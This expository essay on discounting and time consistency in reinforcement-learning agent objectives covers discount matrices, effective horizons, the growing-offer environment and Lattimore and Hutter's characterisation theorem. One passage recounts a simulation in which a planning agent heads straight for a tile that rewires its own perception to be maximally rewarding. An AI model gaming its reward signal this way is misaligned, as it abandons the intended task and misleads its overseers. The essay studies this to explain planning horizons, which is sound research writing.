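# Discounting and myopia in agent objectives: how agents weigh future rewards

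## Objectives as weights on future rewards

Discounting means weighting a reward according to when it arrives. Economists use it to model how people trade consumption now against consumption later. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards, discounting is part of the agent's objective. The designer chooses how much weight each future reward gets, and the agent picks the actions that maximize the expected weighted total. An agent is myopic if only the next few rewards carry much weight, and far-sighted if distant rewards carry substantial weight.

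Over an unending life, the unweighted sum of rewards can be infinite, and infinite totals give an agent no way to prefer one course of action to another. The unweighted sum also values a reward now the same as an identical reward in a thousand years. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, give two corresponding reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite, and it lets the designer decide how much delay should matter. That decision is important in the theory of AIXI, an uncomputable model agent that maximises expected weighted reward over a mixture of all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIξ, the family of agents that includes AIXI.

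### The cycle of action, observation and reward

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give the most general treatment of such weights in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. In their model, time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment immediately returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1.

Everything that has happened before step $t$ makes up the history:

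$$h_{<t} = a_1 r_1 o_1\, a_2 r_2 o_2 \cdots a_{t-1} r_{t-1} o_{t-1}$$

The environment is a probability distribution $\mu$ that gives the probability of each reward and observation, given a history and a new action. This definition allows environments where the latest observation doesn't reveal the full state of the world and where mistakes can't be reversed. As Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS*, the model still simplifies by treating the agent and environment as separate, whereas a real agent is part of its world.

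A policy $\pi$ specifies an action for every possible history, including histories that the agent will probably never see. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of every possible continuation of the present history. Averaging the reward at each later step over those continuations, weighted by their probabilities, gives the policy's expected reward sequence. We write $R^{\pi}(h_{<k})_t$ for the expected reward at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, given history $h_{<k}$.

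Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a diner who eats either pizza or Chinese food every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes having the same meal twice in a row. On the first evening, pizza gives a reward of 1.0 and Chinese food 0.8. After a pizza evening, pizza gives 0.7 and Chinese food 0.8. After a Chinese evening, pizza gives 1.0 and Chinese food 0.5. The policy "always pizza" therefore has the reward sequence 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and so on, while "alternate, beginning with pizza" has 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and so on. Simple economic models give pizza a fixed value, but here the reward can depend on the whole history, so getting sick of pizza is part of the environment and doesn't need to be represented in the weights.

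### Discount vectors and value

A discount vector is the list of non-negative weights that the agent applies to present and future rewards at one decision. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight on reward $r_t$ at decision $k$, with $t$ running from $k$ onward. The value of a policy is then the sum, over all steps still to come, of weight times expected reward:

$$V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<k}) = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t \, R^{\pi}(h_{<k})_t$$

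Suppose that on the first evening, the diner gives the first three dinners weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and all later dinners a weight of zero. "Always pizza" has value 1.0 + 0.35 + 0.175 = 1.525. Alternating has value 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 1.65, so the diner should alternate.

Now multiply all three weights by ten. The values become 15.25 and 16.5, and alternating still wins, by the same proportion. This holds for any vector and any positive constant $\alpha$, because the constant comes out of the sum:

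$$V^{\pi}_{\alpha d^k}(h_{<k}) = \alpha \, V^{\pi}_{d^k}(h_{<k})$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant multiplies every policy's value by that constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy the agent chooses. For example, the vectors (1, 1/2, 1/4) and (0.04, 0.02, 0.01) express the same objective. Lattimore and Hutter restrict weights to the range from 0 to 1, which loses little generality because any bounded vector can be rescaled to fit that range.

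A weighted sum limits the preferences an agent can have. If a steady life and a life of ups and downs have the same weighted total, the agent cannot prefer one to the other. Lattimore and Hutter count this among the known limitations of the economists' model, but argue that history-dependent rewards largely remove it. As in the diner's case, the environment can give higher rewards for steadiness.

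Weights are summable when their total over all future steps is finite. Since rewards never exceed 1, the value of any policy is then finite too. The literature is split on whether to require summability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes it in the definition of a discount function. Lattimore and Hutter leave it out and instead require environments in which the value still obtainable approaches zero over time, whichever policy the agent follows. Without some such condition, a best policy may not exist.

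### A vector for each decision

So far we have considered one decision, which has one vector of weights. An agent that keeps acting needs a vector for every decision it will make, and together these vectors form the discount matrix. Lattimore and Hutter store the vectors as columns. The tables below transpose the matrix, so each row shows the weights for one decision, with time running from left to right.

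The oldest way of filling in the matrix is to slide one list of weights along with the agent. Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1937, in "A Note on Measurement of Utility", the paper from which the discounted utility model of economics descends. In his model the weight on a reward depends only on how many steps away it is, that is, on $t-k$. Such weights are delay-indexed, or sliding. In this example the immediate reward always has weight 1/2, the next 1/6, the one after that 1/12:

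| Delay-indexed | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Decision 2 | – | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Decision 3 | – | – | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The alternative is to attach each weight to the date of the reward and leave it there. These are age-indexed weights, the same from whichever decision the agent views them:

| Age-indexed | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ |
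|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Decision 2 | – | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 |
| Decision 3 | – | – | 1/12 | 1/20 |

The dashes mark past rewards, which no choice can affect. At decision 1 the two agents have the same objective, so they will make the same plan. After that, their weights differ. The weight on $r_3$ rises from 1/12 to 1/6 to 1/2 in the delay-indexed matrix as the date approaches, but stays at 1/12 in the age-indexed matrix.

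Since only ratios matter, though, the telling comparison is between neighbours in a row. The delay-indexed agent counts an immediate reward three times as heavily as the next one, at every decision of its life. For the age-indexed agent that factor is 3 at decision 1, 2 at decision 2 and 5/3 at decision 3, and by decision 100 it has fallen to 1.02. Its weights never move, and yet the agent grows more patient, because the steep early part of the list drops behind it. (Geometric weights, which shrink by the same factor at every step, are a special case. Up to rescaling they are delay-indexed and age-indexed at once.)

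Samuelson's sliding form was standard for a long time. Strotz (1955) used it in continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, and asked when a person who planned by such weights would later abandon the plan. In 2002, Marcus Hutter applied age-indexed weights to general environments in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. He wanted to study agents in the long run, and the total-reward objective he had used until then required him to fix a lifetime in advance. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced the matrix, which lets the vector change in any way from one decision to the next. This covers Samuelson's weights, Hutter's, and many that fit neither pattern.

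They wanted this freedom for two reasons, one descriptive and one about design. First, children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults think about retirement, and a single sliding list cannot represent an agent whose horizon lengthens with age. Second, a growing horizon may help a learning agent explore. But if the ratios differ between rows, the agent may not carry out its own plans. An agent that always does is called time consistent.

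### The effective horizon

An agent with weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on gives some weight to every future reward, so its horizon is literally infinite. An infinite horizon in this sense is not informative, and a better measure is where most of the weight lies.

Start with the normaliser, the sum of the weights remaining at decision $k$:

$$\Gamma_k = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t$$

Dividing a policy's value by $\Gamma_k$, the sum of the weights from step $k$ onward, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, like the rewards. By the scaling argument, this does not change the agent's choices. In the delay-indexed table, $\Gamma_k$ equals 1 at every decision. In the age-indexed table, the weights are $1/(t(t+1))$, so $\Gamma_k$ equals $1/k$.

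The effective horizon is the number of steps, counting the immediate reward as the first, that holds a stated share of $\Gamma_k$. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, takes the share to be one half. Written for any matrix, his definition is

$$h_k = \min\Big\{ h \ge 0 : \sum_{t=k+h}^{\infty} d^k_t \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Gamma_k \Big\}$$

With geometric weights of factor 0.95, each reward counts 5% less than the one before it, and the share of the weight remaining after $h$ steps is $0.95^h$. This share first falls below half at $h=14$, where it is 0.488 (at $h=13$ it is 0.513), so the effective horizon is 14 steps. Hutter says this agent cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. That is a fair rule of thumb but not a strict limit, since 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20. A horizon that holds 95% of the weight would be 59 steps. A horizon is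 therefore only informative if the share of weight it covers is stated, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same share.

The contrast is starker for the two tables, even though both agents start with the same weight vector. The delay-indexed agent puts half its weight on the immediate reward at every decision, so its effective horizon is always 1. For the age-indexed agent, the total weight remaining at decision $k$ is $1/k$, and half of that remains after $k$ further steps. Its effective horizon is therefore 1 at decision 1, 10 at decision 10, and 1,000 at decision 1,000.

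*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses this definition, but with an arbitrary share $\eta$ in place of one half. It relies on the fact that if the weight beyond the horizon is at most a share $\eta$ of the total, and no reward exceeds 1, then ignoring every reward beyond the horizon changes a policy's normalised value by at most $\eta$. A designer who can tolerate an error of 0.05 in the normalised value can therefore ignore all rewards beyond the horizon for $\eta = 0.05$.

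### Three things that look like short-sightedness

An agent's objective is myopic when all or nearly all of its weight lies on rewards within a few steps of the decision. In the extreme case, one-step myopia, only the immediate reward counts. An objective is far-sighted when its effective horizon is long for the task, or grows without limit as the agent ages. Hutter observes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess, so the same weights can be far-sighted in one game and myopic in another. Lattimore and Hutter write that the matrix gives whoever controls the agent "an explicit way to adjust the myopia of the agent".

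Lamont and colleagues built a small environment to show the difference. At any step the agent could collect a reward of 4, or it could forgo that for several steps in a row and reach a reward of 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always waiting for the large one earned 33,000. In the runs with geometric weights, the agent took the small reward throughout when the discount factor was 0.4 or less, and always waited for the large one when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5, where the two policies are closer in value, its choice varied, probably because its search was only approximate. In all these runs the agent knew the environment perfectly and its planner searched 10 steps ahead, so the difference in behavior is due to the weights.

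Shallow planning can produce the same behaviour. Most planners look only a limited number of steps ahead because looking further takes too much computation, but the agent's objective may include rewards well beyond that limit. For this reason, the discount function and the planning horizon are separate settings in AIXIjs, the simulation software that Aslanides wrote and Lamont and colleagues extended. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an agent that plans six steps ahead moves about a grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. A second tile alters the agent itself, so that everything it perceives from then on is maximally rewarding. The agent explores as usual until it is within six steps of the second tile, then stops looking for the first and goes straight to the second, even though the second tile was just as valuable when it was further away.

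A planner that searches $N$ steps and assigns no value to anything beyond them behaves exactly like an agent whose weights drop to zero after $N$ steps, so the two can be hard to tell apart from their behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter analyse the planner as such an agent. Cutting off the weights can make an agent revise plans it would otherwise have kept. For summable age-indexed weights, Lattimore and Hutter show that the resulting loss, measured by the shortened weights of the first decision, is at most $d_N + d_{N+1} + \cdots + d_{2N-2}$, which tends to zero as the search gets deeper.

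In practice, giving an agent more computation helps distinguish shallow planning from an objective that puts little weight on distant rewards, because it improves only the planning. Lamont and colleagues note that their planner had to search at least seven steps ahead to detect the reward of 1,000, but searching ten steps ahead did not help the agent with a discount factor of 0.4. Chess programs, by contrast, combine a shallow search with a long-term objective. As Hutter remarks, they stop searching after some number of moves but give the last position a heuristic score, which stands in for the rest of the game.

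Strotz uses "myopia" in a different sense, and his title has caused some confusion. His myopic planner makes a plan from present preferences and fails to foresee that those preferences will have changed when the time comes to act. Such a planner can still give weight to rewards decades away. For example, a saver may care a great deal about old age and plan to start saving next year, without noticing that postponing will look just as attractive then. Later writers more often use the better term "naive" for such a planner.

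Lattimore and Hutter also describe the opposite case, a recovering alcoholic who knows that he becomes myopic in the evening, so he pours the drink away in the morning. His evening weights favor immediate rewards, but he is not myopic in Strotz's sense because he foresees the change and acts on it. From here on, "myopic" refers to the weights.

### The growing offer

Most of the differences between families of weights appear in one small environment. At each step the agent either takes an offer or waits. Taking it at step $t$ gives an immediate reward of $t/(t+1)$, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent gets this reward only once, and every other step gives zero. Lattimore and Hutter draw the environment as a path on which the agent moves right until it decides to go up and collect the reward. Hutter used a slightly different version in 2006, with a reward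 of $(k-1)/k$ at step $k$, so the rewards start at 0 instead of 1/2.

The payoff rises at every step and approaches 1 without reaching it, so there is no largest payoff to aim for. Nothing is random or hidden. A policy amounts to a choice of date: take the offer at step $n$, or never take it. The reward sequence for "take it at step 3" is 0, 0, 3/4, 0, 0 and zeros ever after. Seen from decision $k$, with the offer still open, the value of planning to take it at step $n$ is therefore a single product,

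$$d^k_n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

and the value of never taking it is 0.

This makes it easy to say how much patience each further wait demands. Taking the offer at step $n+1$ is better than taking it at step $n$ exactly when

$$\frac{d^k_{n+1}}{d^k_n} > \frac{n(n+2)}{(n+1)^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}$$

To prefer step 2 to step 1, the agent must give the later reward more than 3/4 of the weight it gives the earlier one. This ratio must exceed 8/9 for the agent to prefer step 3 to step 2, and 15/16 to prefer step 4 to step 3. By step 99, it must exceed 0.9999 for the agent to wait another step. The payoff grows with every step, but by less each time, so the agent must weight consecutive rewards more and more equally to keep waiting.

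The inequality depends on $k$, the decision at which the agent makes the comparison. At decision 1, the agent compares steps 5 and 6 using its first discount vector. If it is still waiting at decision 5, it compares them again using its fifth, and may reach a different answer. For each family of weights below, we check when the agent plans to take this offer, whether it still agrees with that plan when the step arrives, and whether it ever collects anything.

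## Fixed lifetimes, moving windows and the test for keeping to a plan

The simplest discount vectors contain only ones and zeros, so a reward either counts in full or does not count at all. Three agents of this kind differ only in where the ones stop. The one-step agent counts the immediate reward and nothing after it. The moving-window agent counts the next $H$ rewards at every decision, so its window slides forward as it ages. The fixed-lifetime agent counts every reward up to a set date $m$ and nothing later. Written as weights, the window and the lifetime are

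$$d^k_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t-k < H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad d^k_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \le m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the one-step agent is the window with $H=1$. Window weights are delay-indexed and lifetime weights are age-indexed. In the growing offer, that difference decides who gets paid.

### Who takes the offer

The one-step agent takes the offer at step 1 and ends up with a reward of 1/2, because waiting brings no reward that it counts.

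Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent whose window covers two rewards. At step 1, the agent can take 1/2 now or plan to take 2/3 at step 2. It ignores the 3/4 available at step 3 because that is outside the window. The agent waits, planning to accept at step 2. At step 2, however, the window covers steps 2 and 3, and 3/4 is better than 2/3, so the agent waits again. The next payoff is always larger and always inside the window, so the agent never accepts and never receives any reward.

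A longer window doesn't help. At decision $k$, the best step in the window for collecting is the last one, $k+H-1$, which moves one step later each time the agent takes a step. An agent with a window of 1,000 steps first plans to collect a payoff of 1000/1001. A million steps later, it is still planning to collect a payoff 999 steps away. The value it expects from its current plan keeps rising towards 1, but it never receives anything.

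An agent with a fixed lifetime of 10 steps plans at decision 1 to accept at step 10, for a reward of 10/11. At decision 2 the best date is still step 10, because step 11 never has any weight. At step 10 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent accepts. In general, an agent with lifetime $m$ waits until step $m$ and gets $m/(m+1)$.

| | One-step | Window of 10 | Lifetime of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
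| Plan at decision 1 | accept at step 1 | accept at step 10 | accept at step 10 |
| Plan at decision 2 | – | accept at step 11 | accept at step 10 |
| Plan at decision 10 | – | accept at step 19 | accept at step 10 |
| Reward in the end | 1/2 | 0 | 10/11 |

At decision 1 the window agent and the lifetime agent have the same discount vector, so they make the same plan. The difference between 10/11 and 0 comes entirely from their later vectors. The lifetime agent collects the offer because it runs out of steps. Its effective horizon is about half the number of steps left, so the horizon shrinks over time until, at step $m$, the agent is a one-step agent.

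The one-step agent, the most myopic of the three, therefore does better than an agent with a window of 2 or 1,000. This is a weak argument for myopia, because the one-step agent accepts the smallest payoff in the environment, and a lifetime agent that initially looks just as far ahead as the window agent does better than both. The window agent fails because later steps keep entering its window. At decision 1 it gives step 3 no weight, but at decision 2 it gives step 3 the same weight as step 2.

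In a footnote, Strotz describes a person who would behave like this agent. If a person's weights rose with delay, he writes, the person would become a kind of miser, saving for a planned expenditure and continually postponing it. The window agent postpones in the same way, though its weights are flat and the payoff rises instead.

### The price of a fixed lifetime

A fixed lifetime works well here, but one drawback is that the designer has to know it in advance. Hutter observes that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs. For example, an operator might give an agent a lifetime of 10 steps, be satisfied with its performance, and extend the lifetime by 10 steps at step 9 and by another 10 at step 19. Each time, the agent puts off accepting by 10 steps. If the operator never stops extending the lifetime, the agent never accepts, and the fixed lifetime works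 much like a moving window.

Another difficulty is that the agent doesn't care when rewards arrive, provided they arrive by step $m$. With a lifetime of 100, it will pass up a reward of 0.9900 at step 99 to get 0.9901 at step 100. Hutter thinks this indifference may be acceptable for a finite lifetime, but it becomes serious if $m$ tends to infinity. Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime makes it meaningless to ask how the agent behaves in the long run, a question that much of the theory of learning agents is about.

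Some authors accept these drawbacks to get reliable plans. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents that are part of their environment and whose own actions can be evidence about it. They fix a finite lifetime, after which they suppose the agent is retired. The fixed lifetime keeps total utility finite. Together with a recursive calculation of values, it also prevents changes of plan from complicating their study of decision theory.

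Moving windows are still common. A program for a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, may search every line of play to a fixed depth, assuming the opponent will choose the most damaging replies. On its next turn it searches to the same depth again. Lattimore and Hutter remark that such agents appear in all kinds of problems, even though their weights lead to the worst possible result in the growing offer. They add that serious inconsistency seems rare among game-playing agents, "presumably" because most strategic games have a different reward structure.

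They give no measurements to support this conjecture, but it is plausible. In chess, a player gains nothing by waiting, because a win in five moves is worth no more than a win now. With flat weights, though, the program has no reason to hurry either. If it can force a win whenever it likes, winning now and winning later are tied, and how it breaks ties will decide whether it ever finishes the game.

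### What counts as changing a plan

An agent that acts differently from what one expected may have learned something. Time consistency allows for this because a policy covers every possible history. If the plan is "go to the beach, but if it rains go to the museum", an agent that goes to the museum in the rain is keeping to its plan.

The test is therefore whether the agent follows its plan when it reaches a situation it had planned for. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a single step. The agent fails if it took the action it meant to take, the environment responded in one of the ways the plan allowed for, and the agent still departs from the plan. Strotz had asked whether a consumer would keep to a plan if all their expectations about future desires and means turned out to be correct.

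Everitt and colleagues call such a change of mind an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. Strotz sees nothing patently irrational in it. In his view, the person is doing what is best by today's new weights, and it would be irrational to stick to yesterday's plan merely because it was once the best. The two views are closer than they sound, since Strotz also thinks that a rational person must take the coming conflict into account when making the plan. A window agent fails to do this, because at each decision it assumes that it will carry out the plan it has just made.

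For the formal definition, let $\Pi^*_{d}(h_{<t})$ be the set of policies with the highest value after history $h_{<t}$, when the vector $d$ supplies the weights. There may be several such policies because of ties. Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time consistent if, in every environment, all its vectors pick out the same best policies:

$$\Pi^*_{d^k}(h_{<t}) = \Pi^*_{d^1}(h_{<t}) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and every history } h_{<t} \text{ with } t \ge k$$

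This property is demanding because it must hold in every environment. An inconsistent matrix may cause no trouble in a particular one. If the diner from before counts exactly the next three dinners, his best plan on the first evening is pizza, Chinese, pizza, worth 2.8. On the second evening it is Chinese, pizza, Chinese, worth 2.6, which agrees with the first plan on the evenings they share. He alternates forever and never departs from a plan. His weights are a moving window with $H=3$, and the same weights would make him starve in the growing offer.

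### The characterisation theorem

Checking every environment one by one is impossible, so a test is needed that looks only at the weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix is time consistent exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k \, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

From the date of its decision on, each vector must equal the first vector multiplied by a constant. The constant can differ between decisions, but it must be the same for every reward within a vector.

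The fixed-lifetime matrix passes the test with $\alpha_k = 1$ throughout, since its weights never change. The window of two fails because its first vector gives $r_3$ a weight of 0 and its second gives $r_3$ a weight of 1, and multiplying 0 by a constant can't produce 1. The delay-indexed table in the previous section also fails, because the ratio between its weights changes, which multiplying by a constant can't do. The weights on $r_2$ and $r_3$ are 1/6 and 1/12 at decision 1, a ratio of two to one, and 1/2 and 1/6 at decision 2, a ratio of three to one.

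One direction of the proof needs only the scaling argument from the previous section. Suppose that every vector is a rescaling of the first from its own date on. After any history ending before step $t$, with $t \ge k$, only the rewards from step $t$ onward are still to come. For those rewards, the value of every policy under $d^k$ is $\alpha_k$ times its value under $d^1$. The ranking of policies is therefore the same under both vectors, ties included, and so are the best policies.

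For the other direction, we assume that the matrix is consistent and show that the vectors must be proportional. The proof uses an environment in which the agent reaches a fork at step $k$. One branch gives a reward of $r$ at step $t_1$, the other gives a reward of 1 at a later step $t_2$, and all other rewards are zero. (If $r$ has to be above 1, we can shrink both rewards by the same factor.) With weights $d$, the early reward is worth $r\,d_{t_1}$ and the late one $d_{t_2}$.

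First, the zeros have to match. Suppose the first vector, $d^1$, gives some reward $r_t$ a positive weight and the $k$-th vector, $d^k$, gives it none. Suppose also that the agent must choose between a reward of 1 at step $t$ and nothing. Under $d^1$ the reward is strictly better, while under $d^k$ both options are worth zero, so both are best. The two sets of best policies differ, so the matrix is not consistent. The same argument works with the two vectors exchanged.

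Next, the ratios have to match. When both weights are positive, the early reward is the better choice exactly when

$$r > \frac{d_{t_2}}{d_{t_1}}$$

The ratio of the two weights is the value of $r$ at which the agent switches from one branch to the other. If $d^1$ and $d^k$ have different ratios, setting $r$ halfway between them makes the agent strictly prefer the early reward under one vector and the late reward under the other, which again contradicts consistency. Hence all the ratios agree from step $k$ onward, and two vectors with the same zeros and the same ratios are multiples of each other.

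With the delay-indexed table, an agent can plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one early. At decision 1, the agent values a reward of 1 at step 3 ($r_3$) the same as a reward of 1/2 at step 2 ($r_2$). At decision 2, it values that later reward the same as only 1/3 at step 2. Suppose it must choose between 1 at step 3 and 5/12 at step 2, which is halfway between 1/3 and 1/2. At decision 1, the early reward is worth 5/72, or about 0.069, and the late one is worth about 0.083, so the agent plans to wait. At decision 2, the early reward is worth about 0.208 and the late one about 0.167, so the agent takes the early one. Anyone who knows the weights can build an environment that causes this kind of reversal for any inconsistent matrix.

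In their earlier paper, Lattimore and Hutter prove the same implication geometrically. They treat the two weights as an arrow in the plane. The agent's choice then depends only on whether this arrow makes an acute or an obtuse angle with a second arrow, which represents the two rewards on offer. If two weight arrows lead to the same choice for every possible pair of rewards, they must point in the same direction, so the weights are proportional.

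By the theorem, any list of weights attached to dates gives a consistent matrix if the agent uses the same list at every decision. Up to rescaling, there are no other consistent matrices. The weights may fall slowly or quickly, or even rise. An agent that counts only every seventh reward is consistent, and so is one that cares only about the reward at step 5,000. Consistency therefore doesn't make an objective sensible, and it doesn't limit how patient or impatient the agent can be.

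### Why sliding weights have to be geometric

Delay-indexed weights have much less freedom. By definition, the second vector is the first one moved along by a step, so $d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t$. If the matrix is also consistent, the theorem gives $d^2_{t+1} = \alpha_2\, d^1_{t+1}$. Putting the two together,

$$d^1_{t+1} = \frac{1}{\alpha_2}\, d^1_t \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d^1_t = \gamma^{\,t-1} d^1_1 \quad \text{with } \gamma = \frac{1}{\alpha_2}$$

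Among weights that depend only on a reward's delay, geometric weights are the only ones that are time consistent. Each geometric weight is the same fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, including the limiting case $\gamma = 1$, in which all rewards count equally.

This is Strotz's result, carried over to discrete time. His own proof concerns a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume by a certain date. The best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit would add the same weighted utility at every date, so the plan depends on how fast the weights fall from one date to the next. When the person reconsiders later, the sliding weights have moved, which changes the rate of fall at each calendar date unless the rate was constant to begin with. Strotz calls the constant rate the "harmony case". In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. If the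 relative importance of the two years is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, the person will make the same decision.

He also saw why the weights must keep more than their order over time. In the more general part of his paper, where the utility at each moment can depend on many things at once, he notes that the weights at two different times must be positive multiples of each other. This is already the theorem's condition, applied to sliding weights.

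The theorem's extra freedom applies to weights attached to calendar dates, which can take any value because only weights based on how far off a date is can disturb a plan. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26. If its weight depends on how far off the day is, it will probably rise as the day approaches, but if the day matters because it is his birthday, the weight stays the same. Strotz's model can include date weights in the part that gives the utility of consumption on a particular day.

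The result shows that geometric weights are the only consistent weights among those that look the same from every decision. It does not show that they are the only rational weights, because it leaves open whether an agent's weights ought to look the same from every decision. An agent that grows more far-sighted with age has to reject that requirement, since its weights change as it ages.

### The one-step agent fails on a technicality

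One-step weights are delay-indexed, and they are not geometric if $\gamma$ must be greater than zero, so by the theorem they are inconsistent. The first weight vector is 1, 0, 0 and so on, which gives $r_2$ a weight of 0. The second vector gives $r_2$ a weight of 1, and no constant multiple of 0 equals 1. The agent that took the growing offer at once is therefore formally inconsistent, like the agent that postponed for ever.

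The two agents fail for different reasons. The window-of-two agent reverses its preference. At decision 1 it prefers to accept at step 2, because 2/3 is better than the nothing it expects from step 3, but at decision 2 it prefers not to accept. The one-step agent has no preference at decision 1 about what to do at step 2. It gives every later reward zero weight, so its set of best policies includes every way of continuing. By decision 2 the set has shrunk to the policies that maximise the reward at step 2. The agent fails because the definition compares these sets and they differ, even though whatever it does at step 2 was already allowed by one of its best policies at decision 1.

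The proof arguably has the same gap. The part about ratios produces two strict and opposite preferences. Only the part about zeros covers the one-step agent, and it produces a strict preference on one side and a tie on the other.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 definition instead compared a single best policy for each vector, chosen by "some arbitrary rule" where several were equally good. Under that definition, whether the one-step agent agrees with its earlier self in a given environment depends on the tie-breaking rule. Their later paper compares whole sets of best policies, which removes this dependence but counts a tie that the agent breaks later as a change of plan.

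A looser test would require only that one policy be best at every decision. The one-step agent passes because taking the largest immediate reward after every history is always best by its weights. The agent with a window of two fails. In the growing offer, its only best plan at decision 1 is to accept at step 2, but its only best plan at decision 2 is to accept at step 3. For most practical purposes, the looser test seems closer to what people mean by keeping to a plan, but it doesn't give as tidy a theorem because weights no longer need to be proportional where one vector has zeros.

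Indifference can still do harm. Suppose two actions give the one-step agent the same reward today, but one leads to a state where every later reward is zero. The agent may choose either. If it chooses the one that leads to the bad state, then tomorrow, judged by its new weights, it will be worse off than if it had chosen the other. It hasn't abandoned a plan, because it had none, but its earlier choice means that no later decision can earn any reward.

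### How much a small inconsistency can cost

The test so far requires exact consistency, which almost no matrix would have in practice. A computer rounds the geometric weights it stores, and the rounded vectors will rarely be exact multiples of each other. If a tiny departure from consistency could make an agent postpone forever, the theorem would be of little use to anyone building agents.

Lattimore and Hutter rule this out by measuring the cost. Their measure, the regret at decision 1, uses the first vector throughout. It is the value of the best plan at decision 1 minus the value of what the agent actually does, when it follows the best plan of whichever decision it has reached. They compare neighbouring vectors by adding up the differences between their weights on rewards that are still to come:

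$$\Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty} \left| d^k_i - d^{k+1}_i \right|$$

Now pick a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $t$ be the first step from which the expected value still obtainable, by the weights of decision 1, is at most $\varepsilon$ under every policy. The continuity theorem is then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}$$

The argument goes one decision at a time. Let $L_k$ be the loss, by the weights of decision $k$, from behaving as the agent really behaves instead of keeping to the plan it makes at $k$. Suppose that we switch from the weights of decision $k$ to those of decision $k+1$. Two courses of action can differ by at most 1 in any single reward, so the comparison between them shifts by at most $\Delta_{k,k+1}$. Under the new weights, the plan made at $k+1$ is at least as good as the old one. It follows that

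$$L_k \le \Delta_{k,k+1} + L_{k+1}$$

Applying this repeatedly from decision 1 gives the sum. We only need to trace behaviour before step $t$, because at most $\varepsilon$ can be lost afterwards under the first vector's weights. The 2011 paper's version of the theorem had an extra term, the distance between the first vector and the one at step $t$, which the later proof avoids.

The bound is useless for the window agent, as it should be. Each decision brings one new date into the window at full weight, so $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ is always 1. Over a window of $H$ steps these terms sum to $H$, which is also the largest value any policy could have. The actual regret in the growing offer is $H/(H+1)$, which is everything the agent had planned to collect.

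In the growing offer, the agent fails by the standards of every decision, not only the first. At each decision $k$, by that decision's own weights, accepting at once would be worth $k/(k+1)$, and what the agent goes on to do is worth 0. The agent's failure therefore doesn't depend on letting the first decision judge the later ones. One might object to that privilege, because Strotz compares a person over time to an infinity of individuals, and it isn't obvious why the earliest should judge the rest.

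In general, no proof could give a much smaller bound, because Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose loss nearly reaches it. The agent ignores the immediate reward, gives full weight to every later reward before step $t$, and ignores whatever comes after that. (They add a small weight at the last step to settle what the agent does there.) It walks along a path and can turn off at any time into a lane that gives a steady reward, and each lane gives slightly more per step than the one before. The agent loses nothing it counts by walking on for one more step, so it always plans to turn off at the next one. With $t = 102$ and the small number in the construction set to 0.001, for example, the agent gives up a plan worth 99.9 and gets nothing by its first vector's weights, while the bound is 100.002.

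### Rounding and cutting off

Rescaling the vectors changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour. Geometric weights that restart as $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ at every decision give $\Delta_{k,k+1} = 1$ each time, even though they are consistent and the regret is zero. Before applying the theorem, one has to multiply the later vectors by constants that align them with the first. For exact geometric weights, this makes all the distances zero.

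That leaves the rounding error. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the first weight is 1, the total weight is 20. If the errors in any one vector add up to no more than a millionth on this common scale, neighbouring vectors differ by at most two millionths. After 200 steps a weight of only 0.0007 is left, so the regret is at most 0.0007 plus 200 times two millionths, or about 0.0011 out of 20. Rounding may move the date at which the agent accepts the growing offer by a step if two dates are nearly tied, but it can't make a patient agent put off accepting for its whole life.

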